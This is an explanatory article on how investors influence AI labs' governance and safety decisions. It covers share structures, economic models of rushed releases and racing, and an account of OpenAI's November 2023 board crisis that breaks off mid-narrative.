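# How investors influence the governance and safety decisions of AI labs

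## What investors in AI labs own and what power it gives them

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They need enormous amounts of computing power and have to order it well before customers pay for what it produces. By the time Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in November 2026, it had signed commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Outside investors supply much of the money in return for a claim on the lab's profits and sometimes a say in how its leaders run it.

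Some people expect investors to use that say to hurry labs into releasing models before they are properly tested, while others count investors among the few groups that could make a lab slow down. Both views concern safety decisions, meaning choices about testing, delaying, restricting or stopping a model, or about the people and money a lab assigns to preventing harm. For example, a lab may spend two months checking a new model for catastrophic risks while a rival reaches the market first, pay for security strong enough to keep a foreign state from stealing the model, or decide not to release a finished system. Anthropic mentioned all three kinds of choice when it explained its governance in 2023. Shareholders can lose time or money from each, and much of the benefit goes to people who own no shares.

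### Who invests, and when they expect their money back

A venture capital fund collects money from institutions such as university endowments, buys stakes in young companies, and has to return the proceeds, usually within about ten years. Many of its companies will fail, so it needs a few enormous successes. It gets its money out when another company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange. In an interview cited in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026), Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures described the job as getting "dollars back into foundations and endowments". Menlo's stake in Anthropic was worth about $25 billion at the listing price. But in April 2024, investors at another fund, Bessemer, warned in a memo that they could lose some or all of their money.

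Technology companies that sell computing power have a different interest, because the lab is also their customer. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, obtained internal documents on these partnerships. Its *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes contracts that required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Such an investor starts earning its money back at once and loses less if the lab fails. It may also want the lab's models for its own products, and all three companies build AI that competes with the labs they fund.

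State funds invest a government's savings. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* lists two of them, Singapore's GIC and Temasek, among the backers of Anthropic's spring 2026 funding round, alongside ordinary asset managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price. A state fund can usually wait longer for a return than a venture fund can, and some governments also want other benefits, such as data centres in their own country.

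Employees are investors too, since labs pay them partly in shares. They can't spend those shares while the company is private, so they want chances to sell before it lists. Public shareholders can sell on any trading day, and a lab's managers can see daily from the share price what the market thinks of them. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day and fell 8.5% on their second. When OpenAI filed its own preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, it said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Google DeepMind has no outside investors of its own because Alphabet owns it, so anyone who wants a stake has to buy Alphabet shares.

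### Shares, votes and vetoes in one small company

In an invented example, with sums far smaller than any real lab's, the founders of a lab called Tarn own 7 million shares and its staff own 1 million. A venture fund pays $20 million for 2 million new shares, or $10 each. Tarn now has 10 million shares, worth $100 million at that price, and the fund owns a fifth of them. Each share gives its owner part of whatever Tarn earns or sells for and, normally, one vote.

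Shareholders use their votes to elect a board of directors rather than to run the company themselves, and the board appoints the chief executive. According to Anthropic's summary of the default rules of American corporate law, only shareholders may elect, remove or sue directors. Companies also often pay directors in shares. These arrangements give directors more reason to look after shareholders than anyone else.

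At Tarn the founders hold 70% of the votes and win every election. The fund knows this, so before paying it bargains for two further rights. One is a seat on Tarn's five-person board, where its director will see the accounts, hear about a launch early and vote on it. (Some investors settle for an observer, who attends without voting. Microsoft had one at OpenAI until 2024.)

The fund's other right is a veto over certain actions. Lawyers call such vetoes protective provisions, and they usually come with preferred shares, the class that investors in private companies tend to buy. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, investors can use them to stop a listed action even when a majority of the board and of the voting shares want it. A sample clause from Venture Hacks, an advice site for founders, covers a sale or merger of the company and any new issue of shares that would rank equal to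 or above the investors' own. Such a clause doesn't let Tarn's fund block a model or order its release, but a lab that needs new money every year needs the fund's consent every year, and the fund can ask for something in exchange. Venture Hacks advises investors to use vetoes only against unfair treatment by the majority, but this advice isn't legally binding.

Next, Tarn needs computing power. A cloud company lends it $30 million through a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares if stated conditions are met. The note becomes 2.5 million non-voting shares if Tarn raises at least $50 million from new investors within two years. Otherwise, Tarn owes the $30 million, most of which it will by then have spent on the cloud company's machines.

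Amazon financed Anthropic partly through notes like these. The notes fixed the number of shares Amazon would receive, so it gained whenever the share price rose. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) valued Amazon's claim on 1.84 billion shares at about $152.8 billion when Anthropic listed. Seven technology companies that bought shares alongside the listing had instead agreed to invest fixed sums totaling $26 billion, so they received fewer shares as the price rose.

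Tarn now finds investors who will pay $50 million for 2.5 million new voting shares, or $20 each. If the deal closes, the note converts, and ownership is as follows.

| Holder | Shares (millions) | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 7.0 | 46.7% | 56% |
| Staff | 1.0 | 6.7% | 8% |
| Venture fund | 2.0 | 13.3% | 16% |
| Cloud company | 2.5 | 16.7% | 0% |
| New investors | 2.5 | 16.7% | 20% |

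The founders own less than half of Tarn and still outvote everyone. The cloud company owns a sixth of it and has no vote.

As part of the same deal, the new investors make a tender offer, which is an offer to buy existing shares. They offer to buy up to half a million shares from Tarn's staff at $20 each, so the employees receive up to $10 million and Tarn receives nothing. Real tender offers are larger. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported early talks in which Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer would buy about $6 billion of shares from current and former OpenAI staff. The company can influence who sells and on what terms. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's earlier rules penalised people who had left for competitors.

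### Power without a vote

Votes, board seats and vetoes give an investor formal power, meaning influence it holds by legal right. Informal power comes from what it can offer or withhold.

Suppose Tarn's testers find a worrying ability in its new model before the $50 million arrives, and ask for three more months. Tarn has $24 million in the bank and spends $6 million a month, so the delay would leave it with enough money for one more month. The founders then face pressure to release the model sooner, though nobody votes on anything or mentions safety. The new investors say they will sign once the model is out. The cloud company says it may have to give next quarter's machines to another customer. The tender offer depends on the funding round, so employees who were counting on the cash start asking the founders about dates.

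Investors can also use these powers to push for safety testing. The new investors could refuse to sign until the testers finish, for fear of lawsuits. The cloud company could decline to sell an untested model to its own customers. Whether investors push for or against testing, a threat is effective only if the investor can afford to carry it out. A cloud company that withholds machines from Tarn loses a customer and perhaps the money it lent. A reluctant investor has little influence if five others are waiting to invest.

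In practice, an investor's influence over a company is hard to distinguish from control. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, spent more than a year examining Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI before concluding in 2025 that Microsoft had not moved from "material influence" to "de facto control". The CMA considered commercial realities as well as formal terms, and it acknowledged that no "bright line" separates the factors that create material influence from those that create de facto control, CIO Dive reported.

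Contracts can also give investors a narrow kind of formal power. Anthropic's suppliers hold shares with no general vote, but Zinner notes that they also have contractual rights over when the company can draw financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if rent goes unpaid. These terms bind the investor as well. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in steps, as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. If those milestones are met, AMD can't withhold the money because it dislikes a launch date, though it would have discretion again when negotiating a new contract.

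### Legal devices that limit shareholders

Some labs have adopted a mission-protecting structure, a legal arrangement meant to stop shareholders from overriding the company's stated public purpose. The oldest such structure among the labs is nonprofit control. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it can control a company that does by choosing the company's directors. Investors in the company get no vote in the nonprofit. OpenAI used this structure and also limited what investors could earn; as late as January 2025, the FTC cited reports of a $92 billion cap on Microsoft's share of profits. Such a nonprofit has authority over a business it can't finance by itself, a weakness much discussed since November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and reinstated him within days.

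A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. If Tarn were a PBC, its directors could accept the three-month delay on public-interest grounds, and shareholders would find it harder to sue them for the lost profit. But shareholders would still choose the directors. Anthropic, itself a PBC, has conceded that the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

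Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. Unlike the PBC form, which changes what directors may consider, the trust changes who can replace them. Shareholders may still be able to bypass the trust, because its original design allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to amend it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, calls this provision a kind of failsafe protecting stockholders.

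All of these devices work on formal power. None of them would put another dollar in Tarn's bank account during the three months.

Dual-class structures also weaken outside shareholders, by giving some shares more votes than others. If each of the Tarn founders' shares had ten votes, the founders would hold about 93% of the votes after the new round instead of 56%. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. The structure protects the founders' control, though people sometimes take it for a safety measure because it weakens outside shareholders. Founders who can ignore shareholders can delay a dangerous model,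 but they can also rush it out over shareholders' objections. Anthropic has both a controlling founders' share and a trust, so its founders and its mission are protected separately.

### Why the cause of a hurried launch is hard to identify

Suppose Tarn skips the extra tests and launches on schedule. The founders may have done it to secure the $50 million. A rival may have announced a similar model that week, or a large customer's contract may have set a delivery date. The founders may also have thought the testers were too cautious. More than one of these can be true, and one can strengthen another, since a rival's launch tends to make investors nervous. Investor pressure may also leave no trace, because founders who can guess what an investor wants don't need to be told, and investors prefer to back founders who already want to move fast.

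Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes for prospective shareholders, has the same ambiguity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets it as saying that the company will let in outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless AI begins to improve AI. Anthropic's leaders are making these claims about competitors to investors, and may well believe them. The claims could therefore be explained by competition, by investors' influence or by the leaders' own convictions.

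Different kinds of evidence show different things about investors' influence. A contract shows what an investor could do but, as Zinner cautions, a supplier's rights over Anthropic's financing don't show that it has used them to apply pressure. The FTC, which had internal documents, found that cloud companies varied in how far they had exercised their rights. Private messages and testimony are better evidence of motive, but they tend to become public after a dispute, through people who took sides in it. Share prices show what investors rewarded on a particular day, but not whether any manager cared. Shareholder votes show what owners asked for, although everyone knows the result beforehand when founders hold a majority.

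Comparing AI labs helps separate investors' influence from market pressure, because the labs face many of the same rivals and customers. But there are only a handful of labs, and those with different owners also have different leaders, so it is hard to tell which explains a difference in behavior. Other industries have hundreds of firms, and their ownership sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to safety, which is about as close to an experiment as researchers can get. However, those firms don't make AI, so the findings may not apply to AI labs.

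## What theory predicts about investors and safety

In economic theory, whether an investor wants a lab to hurry depends largely on how much of the possible harm would fall on the investor's own property. A hypothetical release decision shows how much this matters.

Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion. Releasing its new model now, before finishing its tests, would raise its value by $50 billion because it would reach customers before a rival does. It would also create a 1% chance of a disaster that would make the lab worthless and destroy $12 trillion of other companies' market value. Finishing the tests would remove the danger.

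Call the lab's value V, the gain from early release g and the chance of disaster p. For someone whose only investment is the lab, early release changes the value of the whole lab by an average of

g(1 − p) − pV = $49.5 billion − $5 billion = $44.5 billion.

An owner of 1% of the lab is therefore $445 million better off on average. This investor would prefer early release until the chance of disaster reached g/(g + V), or about 9.1%. Neither figure depends on the $12 trillion.

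### Why shareholders can ignore harm to others

Ordering the lab to compensate everyone it harmed would not make shareholders pay the $12 trillion, because limited liability limits their loss to what they paid for their shares. The victims' claims would be 24 times what the lab was worth before the disaster, and by then it would be worth nothing. If shareholders had to pay the claims themselves, early release would cost them another $120 billion on average (1% of $12 trillion), and they would insist on the tests.

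The argument applies mainly to catastrophes. A lab worth $500 billion can pay in full for an accident that costs outsiders $2 billion, so its shareholders have good reason to prevent such accidents, provided the victims can win in court. Limited liability also matters more at companies with little to lose. If the lab were worth only $5 billion but could still gain $50 billion from early release, its shareholders would favour it even if the chance of disaster were as high as 91%.

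### Venture funds and founders

Venture capital funds have a further reason to like risk because they depend on a few very large successes. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of twenty start-ups. It ends up with $400 million if they all double in value, but $600 million if one returns sixty times its money and the other nineteen fail, leaving their founders with nothing. *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (2025) describes venture investors as often caring less about losses at individual firms than about missing a "grand slam".

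Founders can't spread their bets in this way, which tends to make them more cautious. Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that funds overcome this caution with an unspoken bargain. The founders pursue high-risk strategies, and in return the funds let them sell some shares early, keep them in their jobs when the company struggles and arrange a soft landing if it fails. The funds' preferred shares also encourage risk-taking, because they typically entitle the fund to its money back before the founders receive anything. If Tarn, the small lab invented earlier, had sold itself for $20 million just after its first funding round, the venture fund would have taken all of it. Founders who get nothing from a modest sale have a reason to gamble on a huge one. One such gamble is "blitzscaling", in which a company grows so fast that it ships unfinished products and neglects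 long-term risks, including compliance. Outsiders bear part of the risk without compensation.

In an older theory, which Broughman and Wansley want to amend, venture funds restrain founders. Funds pay in stages, usually enough for one or two years, and can refuse the next payment. They can also question the founders at board meetings. Both theories are about start-ups in general, and neither fits a frontier lab very well. A fund with $25 billion of Anthropic shares already has the huge return that venture funds seek. It can now lose far more than it invested, and by the same logic it should become more careful with the lab, at least until it can sell.

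### Races between labs

The $50 billion gain in the example comes from beating a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that competition mathematically as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster.

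Every team values a disaster at 0 and its own success at 1. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, since the AI works only with probability s, and the team's gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

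s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. While s is below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows about capability | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own | 33% | 67% |
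| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in this case and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

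The model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include investors, but investors can change the quantities in it. They add teams by funding new labs, and they may spread knowledge of who is ahead when they compare labs before investing. The model covers only knowledge of capability, so its results aren't a reason for labs to hide their safety tests from investors. An investor with equal stakes in every lab cares little which one wins, though, and Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger.

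The model also covers only one race with one winner, whereas actual labs sell one AI system after another, and customers, courts and regulators can react to a bad system before the next arrives.

### Losses that fall on the lab's own investors

Those reactions give even an investor who owns only the lab some reason to want tests. In the worked example, suppose early release also risks an ordinary accident that costs the lab $50 billion in damages and lost customers. The accident would have to be 89% likely to cancel the $44.5 billion average gain. If the accident cost $150 billion, a 30% chance would be enough. Business losses can make a selfish shareholder careful, but only if they are large or likely. A regulator able to suspend the lab's sales could make them larger.

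The kind of claim an investor holds also matters. A lender collects the same interest whether the lab triples in value or just survives, but loses money if it fails. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, makes the same point about staff and suppliers, arguing that those who receive only salaries or ordinary payments prefer a stable company, while those who also hold shares will accept more risk for a chance of larger profits. Convertible funding falls between debt and shares, and its holder has more reason to think like a shareholder as conversion becomes more likely.

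Patient investors lose less from a delay. Suppose half of the $50 billion is revenue that the lab would still earn a year or two later. An investor who doesn't mind waiting counts only the other $25 billion, and would stop favouring early release at a 4.8% chance of disaster instead of 9.1%. Some research suggests that charitable foundations that own companies, as is common in parts of Europe, can resist short-term profit motives. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that these companies have also done fairly well financially. But a patient investor whose only investment is the lab still has no financial reason to count the $12 trillion.

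### Investors who own a piece of everything

A large pension or index fund may own small stakes in thousands of companies. With holdings this broad, harm that one company does to the rest of the economy lowers the fund's returns. James Hawley and Andrew Williams helped popularise the name "universal owner" for such a fund. *Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) uses the idea to explain why big investors pressed fossil fuel producers to cut emissions. The producers might lose profits, but the investors' other holdings would suffer less from climate change.

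Suppose an investor owns the same fraction of the AI lab and of everything else. Early release still raises the lab's value by an average of $44.5 billion, but it lowers the value of everything else by an average of $120 billion. The investor bears its fraction of the $75.5 billion net loss, so it should want the tests. The next table gives the average effect of early release on the combined value of each investor's companies.

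| Chance of disaster | Lab only | Lab and everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +$48.9bn | +$24.9bn |
| 0.4% | +$47.8bn | −$0.2bn |
| 1% | +$44.5bn | −$75.5bn |
| 5% | +$22.5bn | −$577.5bn |
| 10% | −$5.0bn | −$1,205bn |

A universal owner stops favoring early release once the chance of the danger reaches just under 0.4%, while an investor who owns only the lab favors it until the chance reaches about 9.1%. Below the lower figure both want early release, so a universal owner offers no protection against a danger it considers very unlikely.

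Most investors are somewhere between the two. If an investor owns a fraction a of the lab and b of everything else, early release changes its wealth by an average of

a[g(1 − p) − pV] − bpD,

where D is the $12 trillion. At a 1% chance of disaster, this turns negative when b is more than about 37% of a. A fund with 5% of the lab would want the tests if it also owned at least 1.9% of the rest of the market. Founders and employees, with most of their wealth in the lab, would fall far short of that. So might a cloud company, even if its own shareholders are universal owners.

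Free riding is one of several things that could stop a universal owner from acting on this arithmetic. An investor with 1% of everything would save $755 million on average if the lab finished its tests, but it would save just as much if other investors did the work of persuading the lab. Investors can share the work. Andrus and Simpson, of the Californian public pension fund CalPERS, wrote a response to Condon that described acting through investor groups and lobbying for compulsory reports on climate risk.

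A harder problem is that the savings belong to the fund's clients, and the manager earns only a fee on them. A manager that charges 0.05% a year would earn about $378,000 a year from preserving $755 million of its clients' money. A serious campaign at one lab could easily cost more than that, and rival funds with the same shares would benefit just as much without paying for it.

Some investors also expect to sell before anything goes wrong. If the 1% chance of disaster is spread evenly over ten years, an investor who will sell everything after one year faces only a 0.1% chance, which is low enough to favour early release. This works only if buyers don't notice the remaining danger and lower their offers. The problem is smaller for an index fund, which may hold its shares for decades, although its managers may give less weight to later risks if they don't expect to keep their jobs that long.

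The belief that a rival would release a similar model anyway probably weakens the argument most, since a delay then costs the lab money and may prevent nothing. Early release looks better even to a universal owner if it sees more than a 63% chance that a rival will create the same danger to the rest of the market while the lab waits. An investor who owns shares in both companies could ask both to wait. It also has less to gain from the race, because any part of the $50 billion that the lab takes from the rival only moves between the investor's own holdings. But it can't ask this of a lab in which it has no shares, and such coordination has its own danger. Hart and Zingales (2017) point out in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that managers who serve diversified shareholders may avoid some failures of coordination between companies but may also exploit the companies'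 joint monopoly power.

Even a universal owner counts only harm that lowers the value of its investments, so it counts deaths and political repression only as far as they affect share prices. It also cannot lose more than the value of everything it owns.

Condon's argument also implies a conflict among shareholders. Condon accepts that diversified investors, each with a minority stake, might together direct a company away from maximising its own profits. At the lab in the example, the founders and staff would lose their part of the $44.5 billion, and they could fairly object that the other owners were harming the company to benefit their other investments.

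### Shareholders who care about more than money

Hart and Zingales question the assumption that investors want only money. They note that shareholders also give to charity and pay extra for electric cars. The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave their shareholders to do good with it. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only when someone can undo the harm a company does afterwards at a reasonable price. No donation could reverse the disaster in the example.

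In their model, a company chooses between a "clean" action and a more profitable "dirty" one that does damage d to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ between 0 and 1, where 1 means caring about it as much as about profit. A shareholder votes for the clean action if λ is greater than the extra profit from the dirty action divided by d. For the release decision, that threshold is $44.5 billion divided by $120 billion, or 37%, the same figure as before. A shareholder who owns only the lab and has a λ of 0.37 will therefore vote like one who cares only about their own returns but whose percentage stake in the rest of the market is 37% as large as their percentage stake in the lab.

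However, Hart and Zingales assume that people apply this weight only to decisions for which they feel responsible. Someone might vote for more tests at one lab but also buy shares in a reckless one, because they don't feel responsible for the reckless lab's decisions.

The effect of investors' concern about safety depends on how they express it. Economists use "voice" for voting and engaging with a company, and "exit" for selling its shares or boycotting its products. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) shows that voice achieves the best result for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible. Exit does so only if everyone is significantly responsible, because less responsible investors can buy the shares that responsible ones sell. An earlier version of the paper also found that well-diversified investors have the right incentives when they use voice,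 but not necessarily when they decide whether to join a boycott or sell-off.

Optimism that slight concern is enough for voice to work depends heavily on how much of the harm voters are assumed to take into account. Someone who owns a millionth of the lab gives up $44,500 on average by voting for the tests. If they consider the whole $120 billion of expected harm, they will vote for the tests even if they give it a weight of only one millionth. Hart and Zingales assumed in 2017 that voters count only a share of the harm equal to their share of the company. The required weight is then 37% again, however small the holding.

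Voice also depends on shareholders having enough votes to decide the outcome. Where founders or trustees control a lab, outside shareholders can't impose safety tests even if all of them want to. Broccardo and colleagues found exit more effective than voice when most investors are purely selfish, though neither generally gives the best result. For a private lab, exit mostly means refusing to put in new money.

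### Amoral drift and the replies to it

Hart and Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure can make a company drop social commitments that most of its shareholders support. Suppose the lab in the example has promised to finish its tests and is worth $500 billion. A bidder who plans to skip them can pay up to $544.5 billion, and offers $520 billion. Each small shareholder knows that one holding won't decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it and accepts the higher price. The bidder gets the company even though most of its shareholders would have voted for the tests. Directors who foresee such a bid may skip the tests themselves to keep the share price up. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

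According to ProMarket, this result depends on shareholders judging an action only by its consequences. Shareholders who followed Kant's rule of acting only as they would want everyone to act would have a reason to refuse the bid. Founders can also block takeovers with dual-class shares or a foundation-style board, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic did.

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, first applied the idea to AI companies in December 2023, just after the crisis at OpenAI. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he concluded that if AI became uncontrollable, a safety-minded board would be too late to "pull the plug". He thought good corporate governance could help for a while, but governments would have to regulate catastrophic risks.

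*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the labs guarded against the wrong people. They limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave shares, or a claim on profits, to employees and cloud suppliers, whom they can't replace. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profits as much as any shareholder does, and they can cripple a lab by leaving or by cutting off its computing power. OpenAI's staff had a lot at stake, since a sale of their shares in early 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter's main evidence is the crisis of November 2023, and its account of what happened there is admittedly speculative. But its argument about leverage doesn't depend on the crisis, because it follows from the scarcity of skilled staff and computing power.

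One remedy the chapter considers is giving employees more shares if the lab meets safety goals. But somebody would have to measure safety, and shares that employees receive after three years can't reflect a danger that appears after ten. Another remedy is issuing low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller portion of the company, so they would lose money by pushing the founders to abandon the mission. This debt requires investors willing to accept low returns, and there may be too few of them to finance a frontier lab. Other investors, and employees who doubt the dangers, can go to a less careful rival.

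Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reply that people appointed to protect a mission may also do too much. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept independent directors when Unilever bought it in 2000. These directors could overrule Unilever on Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 they announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions in market value, and in 2022 it let the Israeli firm go on selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter say that OpenAI's board may have done the same in 2023, because several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies.

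Fried and Reiter therefore approve of the provision that lets a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders remove its trustees. They call it a "kill switch" and expect it to deter the trustees from overreaching. Two failures, one of them at an ice-cream company, are not much evidence about how often trustees overreach. Whether the switch makes a lab safer depends on what else the lab's stockholders own. In the release decision, investors with money only in the lab would be tempted to remove trustees who insisted on the tests, while universal owners would want those trustees to stay.

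Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law so that every AI start-up must have a safety committee on its board. This would at least stop investors from choosing a rival because it had no committee. But it would not change the financial incentives, and a committee that delayed a release would still cost the lab's shareholders $44.5 billion on average.

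## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 in testimony and messages

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman was back in the job and most of the directors were leaving. Investors had no right to elect or remove any of those directors, so the crisis is a good test of how much influence investors can have without a vote. It is also unusually well documented, because the trial of *Musk v. Altman* in spring 2026 brought out private messages and sworn testimony from most of the people involved. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, brought the case against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft.

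### A board that investors could not vote out

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a lab that shared its values, to avoid a race, even if this left its investors with nothing.

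Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified in a pretrial deposition that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". But she added that the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Microsoft had some formal power. Under the terms of its first $1 billion investment, in 2019, "major decisions" needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. An internal OpenAI memo listed changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners and any merger or dissolution as examples, but not the choice of chief executive. These details come from GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held an exclusive licence to its technology. But the board could cut Microsoft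 off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a form of AI more capable than people.

In 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining". By January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire's report of the trial.

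Microsoft's wishes were affecting OpenAI's work before the crisis. Mira Murati, who became chief technology officer, wrote in 2022 that the goal people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had called this goal important for keeping Microsoft's investment coming. In January 2023 Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best". This is decent evidence that an investor hurried OpenAI's commercial work. It is weaker evidence about safety, since Murati heard of Microsoft's demand through Altman and neither episode involved a skipped test.

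### Why the board dismissed Altman

By November 2023 the board had three members who worked at OpenAI (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three outside directors (McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora). The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, contains the fullest sworn account of what happened next. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible while most directors were "obviously friendly" with him. Then several directors left in quick succession. At the request of the outside directors, Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo alleging "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

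Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever admitted he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Some of the complaints were about safety reviews. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about a trial of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India without the committee's approval. In these accounts, the India trial comes closest to an investor bypassing a safety check.

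Even so, the board does not seem to have dismissed Altman to slow OpenAI down. Toner denied that this was the aim in a public post after she left the board (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Emmett Shear, whom the board hired as interim chief executive that weekend, wrote that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety".

An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion after its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and that the board's decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale thought the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that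 the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

The review warrants caution because Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI also released only a summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. But the review's main finding matches what Toner and Shear had already said, and neither had an obvious reason to help Altman.

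Directors can't make good safety decisions if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews. In his report, Sutskever also accused Altman of creating an environment that was "not conducive to the development of safe" AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra. Investors helped to overturn the board's decision to remove Altman. That decision did not delay or restrict a model, but the same directors would have had to make any decision that did.

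### From Thursday to Wednesday

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed the document dismissing Altman, and the board told Murati that she would temporarily replace him. On Friday she phoned Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Altman testified that he warned the directors that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos (Lopatto, 2026). The post said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave no details. Brockman and a few researchers resigned by that night, and Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees was offering to follow.

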